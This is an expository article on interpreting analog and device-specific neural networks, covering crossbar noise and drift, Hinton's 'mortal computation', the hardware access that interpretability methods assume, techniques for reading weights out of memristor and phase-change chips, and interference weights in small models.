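# Interpretability of Analog and Device-Specific Neural Networks

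## Analog networks and what interpretability methods need from them

An analog neural network computes with continuous physical quantities, such as voltages and currents, while an ordinary neural network computes with stored digits. Both pass an input, such as an image, a sound or a piece of text, through many simple units. Each unit multiplies the signals it receives by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products, and sends on a result called its activation. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are useful. Nobody writes down the resulting procedure or knows it in advance, so interpretability research tries to work it out from the weights and activations.

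Interpretability methods were developed on digital models, where a weight is a number in a file. A researcher can copy that number exactly, get the same activations each time the network runs on the same input, and stop a run partway to change a value before continuing. Analog hardware makes each of these harder. A weight may be the conductance of a tiny piece of material (how readily it passes current), which differs slightly from that of neighboring pieces, changes over the following weeks and fluctuates while the network runs. Some analog networks are also device-specific, meaning they work properly only on the piece of hardware they were trained on, because they rely on its individual quirks.

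Engineers build analog networks mostly to save energy. Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* that conventional computers move data between a memory and a separate processor, which increasingly limits their speed and efficiency. They add that running networks, as opposed to training them, can account for more than 90% of total energy and cost at scale. A device that stores the weights and multiplies by them in the same place avoids much of the data movement.

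### Multiplying with a grid of wires

Most of the computation in a neural network is multiplying a vector (a list of activations) by a matrix (a table of weights). A crossbar does this with a grid of wires and a tunable resistive cell at each crossing. The chip applies the inputs as voltages to the rows and measures the currents leaving the columns. *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators* (2025), a statistics paper with an analog network as its test case, explains the multiplication with two laws of electricity. Each cell passes a current equal to its conductance times the voltage on its row (Ohm's law), and the currents entering a column add up (Kirchhoff's current law).

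If a column has two cells, of 2 and 3 microsiemens, and their rows are set to 0.1 and 0.2 volts, the cells pass 0.2 and 0.6 microamperes. The column's output current is 0.8 microamperes, which is the weighted sum, obtained without a processor. A real grid has hundreds of rows and columns and does all of its sums at once.

*Hardware-aware training for large-scale and diverse deep learning inference workloads* (Rasch, Mackin and colleagues, 2023) models a crossbar in which each weight has a pair of cells, because weights can be negative but conductances cannot. One cell holds positive values and the other negative, and the circuit subtracts their currents. A large network needs many crossbars. BERT-base, a language model, has 108 million parameters, and storing 85 million of them takes 486 crossbars of 512 by 512 cells. Digital circuits handle the auxiliary steps between multiplications. The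 term "analog network" nearly always refers to this kind of hybrid of analog and digital circuits.

BrainScaleS-2, a research chip that recurs in this literature, stores each weight as a 6-bit digital number rather than as a conductance. According to *Beyond Noise* (Summ, Wang and colleagues, 2026), that number sets a current, the input sets how long the current flows, and each column collects the resulting charge. Anyone can read the stored number exactly, but the current it produces varies from cell to cell, so the effective weight remains uncertain.

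### The noise equation

A compact formula captures what a crossbar returns when a network asks it for the product of W and x:

y = Q_ADC((W + ΔW)·Q_DAC(x) + ε)

The innermost term, x, is the vector of digital inputs. Q_DAC is the digital-to-analog converter, which rounds each input to the nearest level it can produce. It has 255 levels in the standard model of Rasch and colleagues, and 32 on BrainScaleS-2, whose inputs have five bits. W is the matrix of intended weights. ΔW is the difference between those weights and the ones in force during the multiplication, and it includes errors in programming the cells, changes since then, and fluctuations in the cells themselves. The term ε is random noise that the surrounding circuitry adds to each column's output, with a new value each time. Q_ADC is the analog-to-digital converter, which rounds the result to a digital number and clips anything that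 exceeds its range.

The rounding matters less for interpretation than ΔW and ε, which distinguish analog networks from digital ones. An ideal converter rounds the same way on every run, and a digital simulation can reproduce it bit for bit. Many purely digital networks also round their values just as coarsely.

Rasch and colleagues estimated the size of these errors with a model calibrated to phase-change memory, a material whose conductance depends on how much of it has crystallised. They set the output noise to a standard deviation of 0.04 on a scale from −10 to 10, about half of one step of an 8-bit converter. With programming errors and drift included, the typical error of a whole multiplication is roughly 15% of the size of the correct answer, about the same as in a digital network with 4-bit numbers. Unlike the analog error, however, the 4-bit rounding error is the same each time the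 calculation is repeated.

Their model also includes two effects that the compact formula leaves out. The converter or the summing circuit may respond nonlinearly, and the wires' resistance causes a loss of voltage (IR-drop) that depends on where in the grid the current flows and how much of it there is. IR-drop complicates interpretation because it makes the influence of one weight depend slightly on which other inputs are active, so there is strictly no single matrix to recover.

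Because of these effects, the chip computes a different function from the one in the file. When Rasch and colleagues copied the weights of ResNet-18, an image classifier, directly onto simulated crossbars, its error rate rose from 30.5% to 47.9% after one simulated hour and to 55.0% after a year. An explanation of the original file would describe a network that makes far fewer mistakes than the one on the simulated crossbars.

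### Fixed mismatch, drift and run-to-run noise

ΔW and ε mix disturbances that behave very differently over time. The earlier two-cell column shows why an interpreter has to distinguish these disturbances.

If the cell meant to have 3 microsiemens has 3.3, the column delivers 0.86 microamperes instead of the intended 0.80 on every run. This constant deviation is fixed mismatch. Averaging many readings doesn't remove it, because 0.86 is the true value for this device. Mismatch causes errors when an analyst relies on the nominal weights or applies a finding to another chip of the same design. *Contrastive local learning in large nonlinear analog circuits* (2026), a simulation study of circuits that adjust themselves, models fixed mismatch. It draws each transistor's deviations once, with a spread of 10 millivolts in threshold voltage and 0.5% in strength, and holds them constant through training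 and evaluation. A network trained this way can come to depend on its particular deviations.

Drift is slower and harder to pin down. After programming, the conductance of a phase-change cell falls according to an empirical law that Rasch and colleagues take over from measurements:

g(t) = g_P · ((t + t₀)/t₀)^(−ν)

Here g_P is the conductance just after programming, t₀ is 20 seconds, and ν is a drift coefficient whose average lies between about 0.05 and 0.1, depending on the conductance. A cell with ν = 0.05 loses about 23% of its conductance in an hour and about 50% in a year; with ν = 0.1 the losses are about 41% and 76%. The coefficient varies between cells, so drift also changes the ratios between weights, and rescaling the outputs can't fully correct for it as it could if all cells shared one coefficient. Even a careful measurement of the weights therefore becomes inaccurate over time.

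Run-to-run noise differs each time the network processes the same input, so a signal might read 0.79, then 0.82, then 0.80. Averaging helps, since the error of a mean over N runs shrinks as 1/√N. But when a method compares two single runs, the difference may come from chance rather than from what the analyst changed. Where the noise enters also matters. In *Contrastive local learning in large nonlinear analog circuits*, noise of 0.5% of the maximum input voltage affects each voltage reading but not the circuit's electrical state, whereas the ε of a crossbar carries into the next layer. An analyst cannot tell from the jitter alone whether the noise affects the network's computation or only the measurement.

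The three categories are not sharply separated. *Using the IBM Analog In-Memory Hardware Acceleration Kit for Neural Network Training* (2023), a guide to IBM's simulation software, counts slow random fluctuations in conductance as lasting effects because they barely change while the network processes a batch of inputs. It treats fluctuations within a single multiplication separately. In an experiment that lasted a week, the same slow fluctuations would count as run-to-run noise.

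Fixed mismatch stays constant only at a given temperature. Summ and colleagues ran 100 random multiplications on a BrainScaleS-2 chip and computed the mean and spread of the error in each output column. The spread was similar across columns and usually larger than the mean, but in a minority of columns the mean was far larger. When they heated the chip with a heat gun from about 40°C to 90°C, the means shifted by different amounts and in different directions, and one column that had performed badly partly recovered. Overall error grew, mostly because of these systematic shifts, with only a small contribution from noise. Because they drew a new matrix and a new input for every multiplication, the spread must also include some fixed error that varies with the weights in use. Repeating one identical input would separate noise from fixed error more cleanly.

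### Hardware that imitates and hardware that does not

Everything so far assumes a device that copies a digital network operation by operation. *Training of Physical Neural Networks* (Momeni, Rahmani et al., 2024) calls such systems isomorphic. A crossbar, for example, is meant to perform a matrix multiplication, so its error can be measured against the exact product. In the paper's other class, "broken isomorphism", the engineer gives up this correspondence and trains whatever transformation a physical system with adjustable settings naturally performs.

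The idea grew partly out of reservoir computing, in which an untrained physical system (electronic, optical or mechanical) transforms the input in a complex way and only a simple output layer is trained. *Deep physical neural networks enabled by a backpropagation algorithm* (2021) trained the physical transformations themselves, stacked in layers, using a method called physics-aware training. *Physical Foundation Models* (2026) proposes doing this at the scale of today's large AI models and applying the learning directly to the design of the hardware.

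A perfect readout of a crossbar would give the analyst a matrix in the format that existing interpretability tools take as input. A broken-isomorphism network has settings θ and a function y = f(x; θ) that a physical process evaluates, but it may have no intermediate parts that correspond to neurons, layers or weight matrices. Without a weight matrix W, the noise equation can't be applied. Before using interpretability methods, the analyst must decide which physical quantities count as activations, and there may be no physical reason to prefer one choice over another.

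The term "neuromorphic" often appears alongside "analog" but does not imply it. It means brain-inspired, usually with units that communicate in brief pulses, or spikes. BrainScaleS-2 and Intel's Loihi 2 are both neuromorphic, but BrainScaleS-2 does its sums in analog circuits, while Loihi 2 is digital. *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025) ran a model of the fruit fly's wiring on the Intel chip and found that some groups of neurons fired faster or slower than in a reference simulation. The comparison was a check on approximations in the implementation, and the paper does not attribute the differences to device noise.

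### Mortal computation

The best-known statement of what device-specificity implies comes from Geoffrey Hinton. By late 2022, he was predicting computers that would be "neuromorphic" and "mortal", according to a press report quoted by Benzon (2022). The theme also appears in Hinton's first paper on the Forward-Forward algorithm, a learning rule that doesn't use the usual backward pass through the network.

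In the lecture abstract *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton argues that digital computers are designed so that people can tell them exactly what to do. This requires precise manufacture and a lot of energy, but it gives the model a kind of immortality, because any number of machines can run exactly the same one. Hinton argues that a computer that learns what to do has less need to be digital. It could run on very low-power analog circuits and exploit the peculiarities of one chip, provided the learning algorithm can use those peculiarities "without having a good model" of them. What it learns would then be tied to that chip: "When the hardware dies, so does the learned knowledge." A successor could only learn to imitate the old chip's outputs, which Hinton calls slow and painful.

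People worried about opacity usually pay too little attention to the clause about lacking a good model. Mortality alone only prevents copying. But if nobody needs an accurate description of the device to train it, nobody will have one when they need to explain it. *Hinton*, a short forum post by the gears to ascension (2023), describes the prospect of chunks of trained matter that meet the outside world at their boundaries and are "otherwise inscrutable". The same writer doubted that copying would be so hopeless, and suggested scanning a chip offline and training a second AI to translate the scan for new hardware.

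Engineers disagree about how closely analog networks must be tied to individual devices. Ulmann and colleagues adopt Hinton's term "mortal" and hold that a network must be trained, or at least fine-tuned, on the specific system that will run it. Rasch and colleagues think that preparing every chip individually would cost too much for widespread use. They retrain each network once, in software, with realistic noise added, so that one set of target weights can serve a whole family of chips. In their simulations, five of eleven networks came within 1% of full digital accuracy an hour after programming, and the largest accuracy loss fell from 21.8 to 2.7 percentage points. The large image classifiers still missed the 1% target. On a physical BrainScaleS-2 chip, Summ and colleagues got the best resistance to heat by training with the chip in the loop and calibrating for the temperature.

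This disagreement matters for interpretability because a network trained in software for a family of chips has a digital original, which an interpreter can study and then compare with the version on each chip, while a truly mortal network has none. For now, language models are in the first group. *Analog Foundation Models* (Büchel, Chalas and colleagues, 2025) reports that off-the-shelf models fall short of 4-bit-level performance on analog hardware, and it adapts existing digital models, Phi-3-mini and Llama-3.2-1B, to tolerate the noise.

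### What the methods do and what access they assume

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) divides the field by starting point. In reverse engineering, researchers break the network into parts and try to work out what each one does. In concept-based work, they start with a concept that people care about and look for parts that correspond to it. Five methods cover most of what analog hardware would have to support.

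Weight analysis means inferring a network's algorithm from its weights, which give the strength and direction of the connections between its units. Analyzing single neurons this way rarely reveals much, because most respond to several unrelated things.

A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that learns to predict a property of the input from activations. If a probe can predict from one layer's activations whether a sentence is in the past tense, that layer contains information about tense. This doesn't show that the network uses the information, because probes detect correlations, as Sharkey and colleagues stress.

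Sparse autoencoders address the problem of neurons with several meanings. A sparse autoencoder approximates an activation vector a as a sum, a ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where the directions d come from a large learned dictionary and training pushes nearly all of the coefficients f to zero. The directions are meant to have one meaning each. By mid-2024 researchers could apply the technique to models with billions of parameters, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026).

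Activation patching tests whether an internal signal has a causal effect on a network's output. The researcher records the signal while the network processes one input, then swaps it in while the network processes a second input. If the output changes, the signal matters for it. Researchers can also use these swaps to test a proposed explanation of the network, which fails if it predicts their effects incorrectly.

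Attribution estimates the same sort of influence without doing the swap. It computes the gradient of the output with respect to an internal signal, or how fast the output would change if the signal were nudged, and multiplies it by the size of the change in question. One pass gives an estimate for every part of the network, but the method treats the network as locally linear.

| Method | Exact weights | Activations | Repeated runs | Writing values in | Gradients |
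|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight analysis | Yes | Only to check the result | No | No | No |
| Probe | No | Yes, with labelled inputs | No, but signals must keep their meaning between fitting and use | No | No |
| Sparse autoencoder | No | Yes, in very large numbers | No, with the same proviso | No | No |
| Activation patching | No | Yes | Yes: two runs that differ only in the patch | Yes | No |
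| Attribution | Usually, to compute the gradients | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Digital computers meet these requirements easily, so papers in the field seldom list them. On analog hardware, each requirement poses its own difficulty. Gradients normally come from backpropagation, which Ulmann and colleagues describe as poorly suited to analog circuits because it tends to need dedicated circuitry and mismatch corrupts the result. Writing values in is also difficult. *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators* had to develop its statistics without being able to set any individual conductance to a chosen value, in the hardware or in its simulator. Each requested value produces a random draw from somewhere near it.

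Access to activations depends on where the chip converts analog signals to digital. On BrainScaleS-2 every column has its own analog-to-digital converter (ADC), as *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) describes, so the output of each multiplication is available as a number. Ulmann and colleagues write of an "ADC wall", where conversion uses more energy and chip area than the analog computation it serves. Their ideal accelerator would keep every intermediate activation analog and convert only the final output, which would save energy and area but leave no digital record of the intermediate activations for interpretability methods to use.

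### Who has asked, and about which machines

Can Rager and Kyle Webster raised the question of hardware interpretability in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, whose references date it to December 2022 or later. Their example was the nanowire network, which lacks the regular layout of a crossbar. It is made by placing a drop of liquid full of tiny wires on an insulating surface and letting them settle. The wires form a different tangle in each device, with no blueprint, and the junctions between them change as signals pass. Rager and Webster regarded the unknown structure as a major challenge for interpretability. At the time, they knew of no algorithm that could train such a network purely by changing its junctions and wiring. They expected an external digital computer to do the training and thought it might also serve as a reference for understanding the network.

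They also wrote that they were "not aware of active research" on interpretability at the hardware level, and recommended paying hardware researchers to start some. Nearly four years later, this is still mostly true. Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026) come closest to a direct reply in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, which compares digital, analog, chemical and mechanical hardware by how well each would suit more interpretable models. They are unenthusiastic about analog electronics because, they argue, noise makes it harder to identify the precise states behind a behaviour, citing work by Kiener and co-authors on the ethics of analog AI. They did not test this claim experimentally. The survey by Barez and colleagues has a section on whether methods transfer beyond transformers, the architecture of today's language models, but none on analog or neuromorphic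 hardware.

Analog hardware is already available for interpretability experiments. The BrainScaleS-2 chip that Summ and colleagues heated in 2026 was classifying spoken commands with a three-layer network of about 345,000 weights, which is tiny by current standards and convenient to analyze. IBM's HERMES project chip stores weights in phase-change cells. *The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing* (2024) uses hardware measurements to model the chip's weight noise, read noise, output noise and drift separately, as interpretability work would require. *All-in-One Analog AI Hardware* (2025) describes resistive memory cells meant for both training and inference on one chip. The company anabrid makes LUCIDAC and REDAC, programmable analog computers for solving differential equations rather than running ready-made networks.

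Research on larger networks relies more on simulation. *ROMER* (2026) studies language models that route each piece of text to a few specialised sub-networks. It simulates noise using a model that it compares with effects on a chip. It also considers storing the language model's attention keys and values, which serve as its working memory of the text so far, as conductances. In such a design, programming imperfect cells could alter even activations before anyone reads them.

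## Reading the weights out of analog hardware

The weights of an analog network must be measured before anyone can analyze them, while the cells drift and the measuring circuit adds noise. Measurement works better on crossbars than descriptions of "3-bit" or "4-bit" analog weights suggest, because those figures mostly describe how closely a chip matches its intended weights. Writing a weight is hard because cells respond nonlinearly and asymmetrically to programming pulses, as Ulmann and colleagues note. Interpretability work requires the weights actually on the chip, even if they differ from the intended ones. Measuring them is much harder in physical systems whose interiors can't be accessed.

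### Measuring one cell

The direct method is to apply a small voltage across one cell and divide the current by the voltage, which gives the cell's conductance. In a bare grid, however, current can also flow through other cells. Suppose a grid has two rows and two columns, and every cell has a conductance of 1 microsiemens. If a tester applies a voltage between row 1 and column 1 and leaves the other two wires unconnected, the measured current includes both the current through the chosen cell and the current through the other three in series. Those three together conduct 0.33 microsiemens, so the chosen cell appears to have a conductance of 1.33 microsiemens instead of 1. *Nanoscale memristive devices* (2026) calls this the sneak current path problem. Designers usually solve it by giving each cell a transistor that disconnects it when idle. Grounding the unused wires also works in principle,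 because every wire of a crossbar reaches the edge of the grid.

IBM's HERMES chip can read its memory cells individually. It has 64 cores, each with a grid of 256 by 256 weights, and each weight has four phase-change cells, two for positive values and two for negative. *A 64-core mixed-signal in-memory compute chip based on phase-change memory* (Le Gallo, Khaddam-Aljameh et al., 2022) describes a read as a 0.2-volt pulse of 512 nanoseconds after 256 nanoseconds of preparation. The chip selects one diagonal of the grid at a time. Because a diagonal has one cell in each row and column, the 256 converters can work in parallel. At that rate, the pulses needed to read all 262,144 cells of a core once would take less than a millisecond.

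Low resolution limits single-cell reads. The largest weight that one cell can reliably hold registers as only 80 counts on the converter, and programming stops once a cell reads within 5 counts of its target. In *Gradient descent-based programming of analog in-memory computing cores*, Büchel, Vasilopoulos and colleagues (2023) attribute the low resolution to the converter's range, which has to cover the current of a whole column of conductive cells. A single cell's current, below 1 microampere, is near the bottom of that range. When they tried phase-change cells with a lower maximum conductance, single-cell reads became so imprecise that programming based on them produced large errors.

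### Solving for a whole matrix

Reading several cells together uses more of the converter's range and can also reduce noise. In the earlier example of a column with cells of 2 and 3 microsiemens, the tester drives both rows with the same voltage, then repeats the measurement with the second row's voltage reversed. Without noise, the readings are 5 and −1. Half their sum gives the first cell, 2, and half their difference gives the second, 3. Each estimate averages the noise of two readings, so its variance is half that of a single read.

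The trick also confines a constant error to the first cell. If the amplifier adds 0.1 to every reading, the readings become 5.1 and −0.9. The first cell then comes out as 2.1, but the second is still exactly 3.

*HARP* (Choi, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) extends this to columns of N cells with Hadamard matrices, which are tables of +1 and −1 whose rows are all perpendicular. Using the N rows as read patterns measures the N cells with 1/N of the noise variance of reading each cell once, and a constant offset spoils only one cell. Repeating single-cell reads can't remove the offset, because each repetition passes through the same amplifier. The scheme is meant for checking cells during programming. In simulations with severe read noise, an image classifier lost more than 20% accuracy with ordinary checks and 0.6% with Hadamard ones. The method reduces only noise from the amplifier and converter.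 When the cells themselves fluctuate, each combined reading contains the fluctuations of all N cells and the advantage disappears.

An analyst can also send in many random vectors x, record the outputs y, and compute the matrix Ŵ that minimizes the total squared difference between y and Ŵx. A column of 256 cells has 256 unknowns, so the method needs at least 256 independent vectors. Additional vectors reduce the effect of noise on the estimate. Le Gallo and colleagues sent 2,048 vectors to each core.

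They then split the chip's total error into two parts. The linear part is the difference between Ŵx and the product of the intended weights and x, and comes mostly from imprecise programming. The residual, y − Ŵx, is the error that no matrix can account for, such as converter nonlinearity, momentary noise, leakage and voltage loss in the wires. When each weight used one cell, the residual was negligible next to the linear part. The chip was therefore doing almost exactly a matrix multiplication, but with the matrix Ŵ estimated from the 2,048 vectors instead of the one in the file. With two cells per weight, the programming error shrank and the residual became noticeable.

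Reading cells individually and estimating the whole matrix can give different results for the same chip. Büchel and colleagues programmed their cores by reducing the error of entire multiplications rather than bringing each cell to its target. When read individually, the cells were further from their targets than with the standard method, but the multiplications were more accurate. They suggest that the procedure compensates for small nonlinearities in the circuit. The whole-matrix estimate is better for interpretability because it describes what the cells do while the network is running.

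Even a perfect reading of the cells may not give the network's original weights. *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (Karfakis and Gupta, 2026) describes a way to protect networks from hardware errors by mixing the rows and columns of each weight matrix before programming, which spreads out unusually large weights. Digital circuits undo the mixing afterwards. The cells hold R_out·W·R_inᵀ instead of W, where the two R matrices are Hadamard rotations, so no cell corresponds to a connection between two particular neurons. An analyst who has a record of the rotations can easily reverse them, and doing so doesn't increase the total reading error because rotations preserve lengths.

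### How many levels a cell has

Two conductances are distinguishable if the gap between them is several times the typical reading error. A cell with a range from G_min to G_max and a reading error σ therefore has about

L = (G_max − G_min) / (mσ)

levels, where m is a safety margin. The count depends on how long one reads as well as on the cell. *Multi-Level Resistive Synapses for On-Chip Neural Networks* (2026), a modelling paper, takes a margin of six standard deviations and a read of about 10 nanoseconds. Thermal noise alone would then allow about 900 levels, of which drift and random programming errors leave about 256. Thermal noise shrinks with slower reads, so a read a hundred times longer would raise the first number about tenfold.

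The best-known measurement is by Rao, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Thousands of conductance levels in memristors monolithically integrated on CMOS*. A memristor is a cell whose resistance depends on the voltages applied to it earlier. The team used high-resolution circuits outside the chip to set one memristor to 2,048 levels, 2 microsiemens apart, and the chip's own circuits to program a full array of 256 by 256 cells to 64 levels. *Continuous Kinetic Model of Counterion-Mediated Redox Switching in 14-Bit Molecular Memristors* (2026) concerns cells with a nominal 16,384 levels, but treats noise as what ultimately determines the effective resolution. It derives its noise model from 75,000 measurements on 3,000 devices.

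Precision is lower for whole multiplications. Le Gallo and colleagues found that their chip was about as precise as a digital one with 3-bit weights when it used one cell per weight, and as one with 3- to 4-bit weights when it used two. In *Analogue Phase Change Computational Memory with High Precision Reads*, Syed, Coccia and colleagues (2026) got more than 5 bits from a small array of redesigned phase-change cells, each with a thin conducting layer that carries the reading current past the unstable part of the material.

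| Source | Figure | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues | 2,048 levels (11 bits) | One cell with external precision circuits |
| Rao and colleagues | 64 levels (6 bits) | A full array with the chip's own programming circuits |
| Le Gallo and colleagues | 3 to 4 bits | Multiplication on the HERMES chip, compared with the intended weights |
| Syed and colleagues | More than 5 bits | Multiplication on a small experimental array, compared with the intended weights |
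| Karfakis and Gupta | 4.62 bits after 1 second, 4.17 after 5 days | Simulated phase-change weights, compared with the intended ones |

The first row describes how well levels can be told apart. The last three include errors in writing the intended values and, in the simulated case, the drift since then. Neither prevents anyone from measuring the present values, so an interpreter who reads a HERMES core is not limited to 3 or 4 bits.

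A single noise figure cannot describe every cell. Nyáry, Balogh and colleagues tracked noise in tantalum-oxide memristors as they switched and found that it varied about tenfold between switching cycles that otherwise looked alike (*Benchmarking stochasticity behind reproducibility*, 2024). A careful readout has to estimate each cell's error from repeated reads, and estimate it again whenever the cell is reprogrammed.

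### Averaging, drift and slow noise

If each read of a cell has a random error of 2%, averaging 100 independent reads reduces the error to 2%/√100, or 0.2%. That is enough to tell apart a few hundred levels near the top of the range, or fewer if the analyst wants a safety margin.

If the reads take 100 seconds, starting 1,000 seconds after programming, and the cell's conductance drifts as t^(−0.05), the conductance falls by a factor of 1.1^(−0.05) = 0.9952 during the reads. This drop of about 0.5% is more than twice the error that averaging was meant to leave. The plain average is close to the conductance halfway through, about 0.24% below the starting value. If the analyst instead reads one part of the array first and another part last, the part read last looks systematically weaker, although nothing about the network's computation distinguishes it.

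A drift model solves this by fitting a starting conductance and a drift coefficient to the time-stamped reads, then calculating every weight for the same moment. An average coefficient for the whole array may be too crude. If a cell's true coefficient is 0.07, correcting with an average of 0.05 leaves an error of about 0.2% over those 100 seconds.

Using better cells and waiting longer before measurement both reduce drift. The cells made by Syed and colleagues with the smallest electrode contact had a median drift coefficient of 0.006, which would mean a fall of less than 0.06% over the same period. Drift also slows with time, so an ordinary cell with a coefficient of 0.05 loses only about 0.006% in 100 seconds if the analyst waits a day before starting. Waiting doesn't help with comparisons over longer periods, because the same cell loses about 10% between the first day and the eighth.

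Temperature can matter more than either. Syed and colleagues measured how conductance rises with temperature in the high-resistance state and found an average activation energy close to 0.10 electronvolts, which means conductance rises by about 1.3% per degree near room temperature. To measure conductance to within 0.2%, an analyst would have to hold the temperature of such cells to within about 0.15 degrees, or measure the temperature and correct for it.

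Even with a drift model, averaging N reads shrinks the error as 1/√N only if each read's error is independent of the last. In phase-change cells much of the noise is slow, so reads taken close together have correlated errors. *Accurate Emulation of Memristive Crossbar Arrays for In-Memory Computing* (2020) models the noise power as proportional to 1/f, where f is the frequency, so slower fluctuations are stronger. The paper tests this model with current measurements from 100 cells, sampled 112,000 times a second for about nine seconds. It estimates the noise from only the last second, because by then drift had slowed enough not to be mistaken for noise.

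Noise with a 1/f spectrum has equal power in every tenfold range of frequency. If it covers eleven such ranges, from fluctuations lasting a microsecond to ones lasting about a day, averaging for one second smooths out roughly the fastest six and leaves the other five. The error therefore falls only to √(5/11), or 67%, of its original size. Averaging for a hundred seconds reduces it to about 52%. If the errors were independent, averaging a million reads in the first second would have reduced the error by a factor of a thousand.

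The remaining slow variation is part of the weight during the second in question. It counts as an error only in a description meant to stay accurate the next day.

### When the cells are out of reach

All this assumes that a wire leads to each end of every cell, but many physical networks have internal junctions with no terminal of their own. For example, when two resistors are connected in series, measurements at the outer ends reveal only their combined conductance, which infinitely many pairs of resistors could produce.

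Sometimes the interior can be worked out anyway. Take three terminals, each connected to one hidden junction by a resistor, with conductances a, b and c. By applying voltages to the terminals and measuring currents, a tester obtains an effective conductance for each pair:

λ₁₂ = ab/(a+b+c),  λ₁₃ = ac/(a+b+c),  λ₂₃ = bc/(a+b+c)

These are three equations for three unknowns, and the solution for the first is

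a = (λ₁₂λ₁₃ + λ₁₂λ₂₃ + λ₁₃λ₂₃) / λ₂₃

In the 1990s, the mathematicians Edward Curtis and James Morrow, with David Ingerman, worked out when terminal measurements determine every conductance in a circular planar network. Such a network can be drawn inside a disk with no crossing wires and all its terminals on the rim. Terminal measurements determine every conductance exactly when the network is "critical", meaning that deleting any resistor, or shrinking it to a point, breaks some set of separate paths between terminals. A network with two resistors in series is not critical, since shrinking one of them to a point breaks no path.

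The number of terminals also limits how many resistors can be recovered. Measurements at n terminals yield n(n−1)/2 independent numbers, which cannot determine more than that many resistors. Square grids with terminals along all four sides pass both tests. A grid with 256 junctions on a side has 131,584 resistors, and measurements at its 1,024 terminals yield 523,776 numbers, which determine every resistor in exact arithmetic.

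In practice, the recovery amplifies measurement error, even in the three-resistor network. If a is 100 and b and c are each 1, then λ₁₂ and λ₁₃ are about 0.98, while λ₂₃ is only about 0.0098 because the strong connection to terminal 1 diverts nearly all the current. If the tester overestimates λ₂₃ by 0.001, about 0.1% of the larger readings, the formula gives a = 91 instead of 100, a 9% error.

In a grid, similar amplification happens repeatedly. The method finds the outermost resistors first, subtracts their effect, and treats what remains as a smaller network with its own boundary. Errors from each step carry into the next, and deeper resistors also have less influence on the terminals. If each layer multiplied the error by ten, five layers would turn an error of one part in a million into an error of 10%. The grid with 256 junctions on a side has about 128 layers, so no realistic instrument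 would be precise enough to recover its center this way.

The theory also assumes a known wiring diagram. Measurements at the terminals cannot distinguish the three-resistor star from a triangle of resistors with conductances λ₁₂, λ₁₃ and λ₂₃. This is a serious problem for the nanowire tangles that Rager and Webster worried about, which the planar theorem doesn't cover anyway because their wires cross.

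Weights are least accessible in physical foundation models. The main example in *Physical Foundation Models*, which is still hypothetical, is a block of glass whose parameters are variations in refractive index, each about one wavelength of light across. A network with 10¹² parameters would fit in a tube a millimeter wide and a meter long. Light would enter at one end and leave at the other, and no wire or detector would reach the inside. According to the paper, repair and reverse engineering would likely be "practically impossible at microscopic scales".

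The proposed tube's parameters would probably be hard to recover from measurements at its ends. The tube has about 10⁴ inputs and as many outputs. Weak light passes through linearly, so the tube's response to it is fully described by a table of 10⁸ numbers, or one for every 10,000 parameters. Stronger light makes the glass respond nonlinearly, so combinations of inputs provide further equations, and there could be enough of them to determine the parameters. But measurement errors would presumably be amplified as they are in resistor grids, and the tube is far deeper than any such grid.

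The problem is less severe than this suggests, because fabricating such a device requires a design. Unlike Hinton's mortal computers, the device would therefore come with a description of its intended interior. Manufacturing variation and later damage would make the description somewhat wrong for each copy, and terminal measurements could test the size of the discrepancy. The paper also favors modular designs, partly because they would be more interpretable. Measurable connections between modules would split one deep recovery problem into many shallow ones.

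An analyst doesn't need to recover every parameter to predict a device's outputs. If two sets of internal parameters give the same outputs to within the noise for all inputs, either set predicts the device equally well. Explaining how the device works does require knowing which set it has, because the two may produce the same outputs in different ways. For prediction alone, an analyst could fit a digital model to the device's inputs and outputs and ignore its interior.

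### How much precision an explanation needs

Researchers can test a readout by loading the measured weights into a digital simulation and checking whether it behaves like the chip. Noise in the readings affects the rebuilt network in the same way as programming noise of the same size, so studies of programming errors give a rough idea of the precision required. Karfakis and Gupta simulated ViT-B/16, an image classifier, on resistive memory cells five days after programming, with weights precise to a little under 4 bits. Its accuracy was 24.8%, compared with 84.5% in exact arithmetic. With half the noise, equivalent to one more bit of precision, the unmodified network came close to its full accuracy.

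The distribution of the weights matters as well as the bit count. With the original noise but rotated weights, the same classifier reached 82.9%. Before rotation, a few very large weights stretched the scale, so an error that was small compared with the largest weight was large compared with a typical one. A careful crossbar readout can achieve the about 5 bits this model needs without rotation.

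However, building a model that behaves like the chip is much easier than understanding that model. The most relevant evidence on understanding comes from networks whose weights are known exactly. Neural networks represent more features (properties of the input) than they have dimensions, so the features share dimensions and overlap, which researchers call superposition. To see how one feature affects another, an analyst multiplies the weights along the path between them to get a "virtual weight". Because of the overlap, many virtual weights connect unrelated features.

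*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) calls these accidental connections interference weights. The network does compute with them, but they don't help its performance and may hurt it. In the paper's first toy network, which squeezes 100 features through 20 dimensions, the useful weights stand out by size. In a more realistic toy network, the sizes of the two kinds overlap, as they had appeared to in earlier work on a real language model. When that happens, an analyst can't remove the interference by ignoring small weights.

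Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for the same thing in a trained model. The model has one layer and 2.9 million parameters, all known exactly, which expand into about 331 million virtual weights. One set of these connects each piece of text directly to the model's predictions for the next piece. The largest weight from "IN" favors "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so this weight can only make predictions worse. They found both helpful and harmful weights at every size.

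It worked better to estimate how much each virtual weight changes the model's output, averaged over about 537 million pieces of text. When the researchers removed the 70% with the least effect, the model's loss, a measure of prediction error, rose by only 0.01 from about 3.3. Removing weights by size harmed the model much more. But nearly half of the virtual weights they sampled were helpful on average, which leaves tens of millions to explain in a model that is very small by current standards. They suspect that the remedy is to choose better features rather than to improve the filter.

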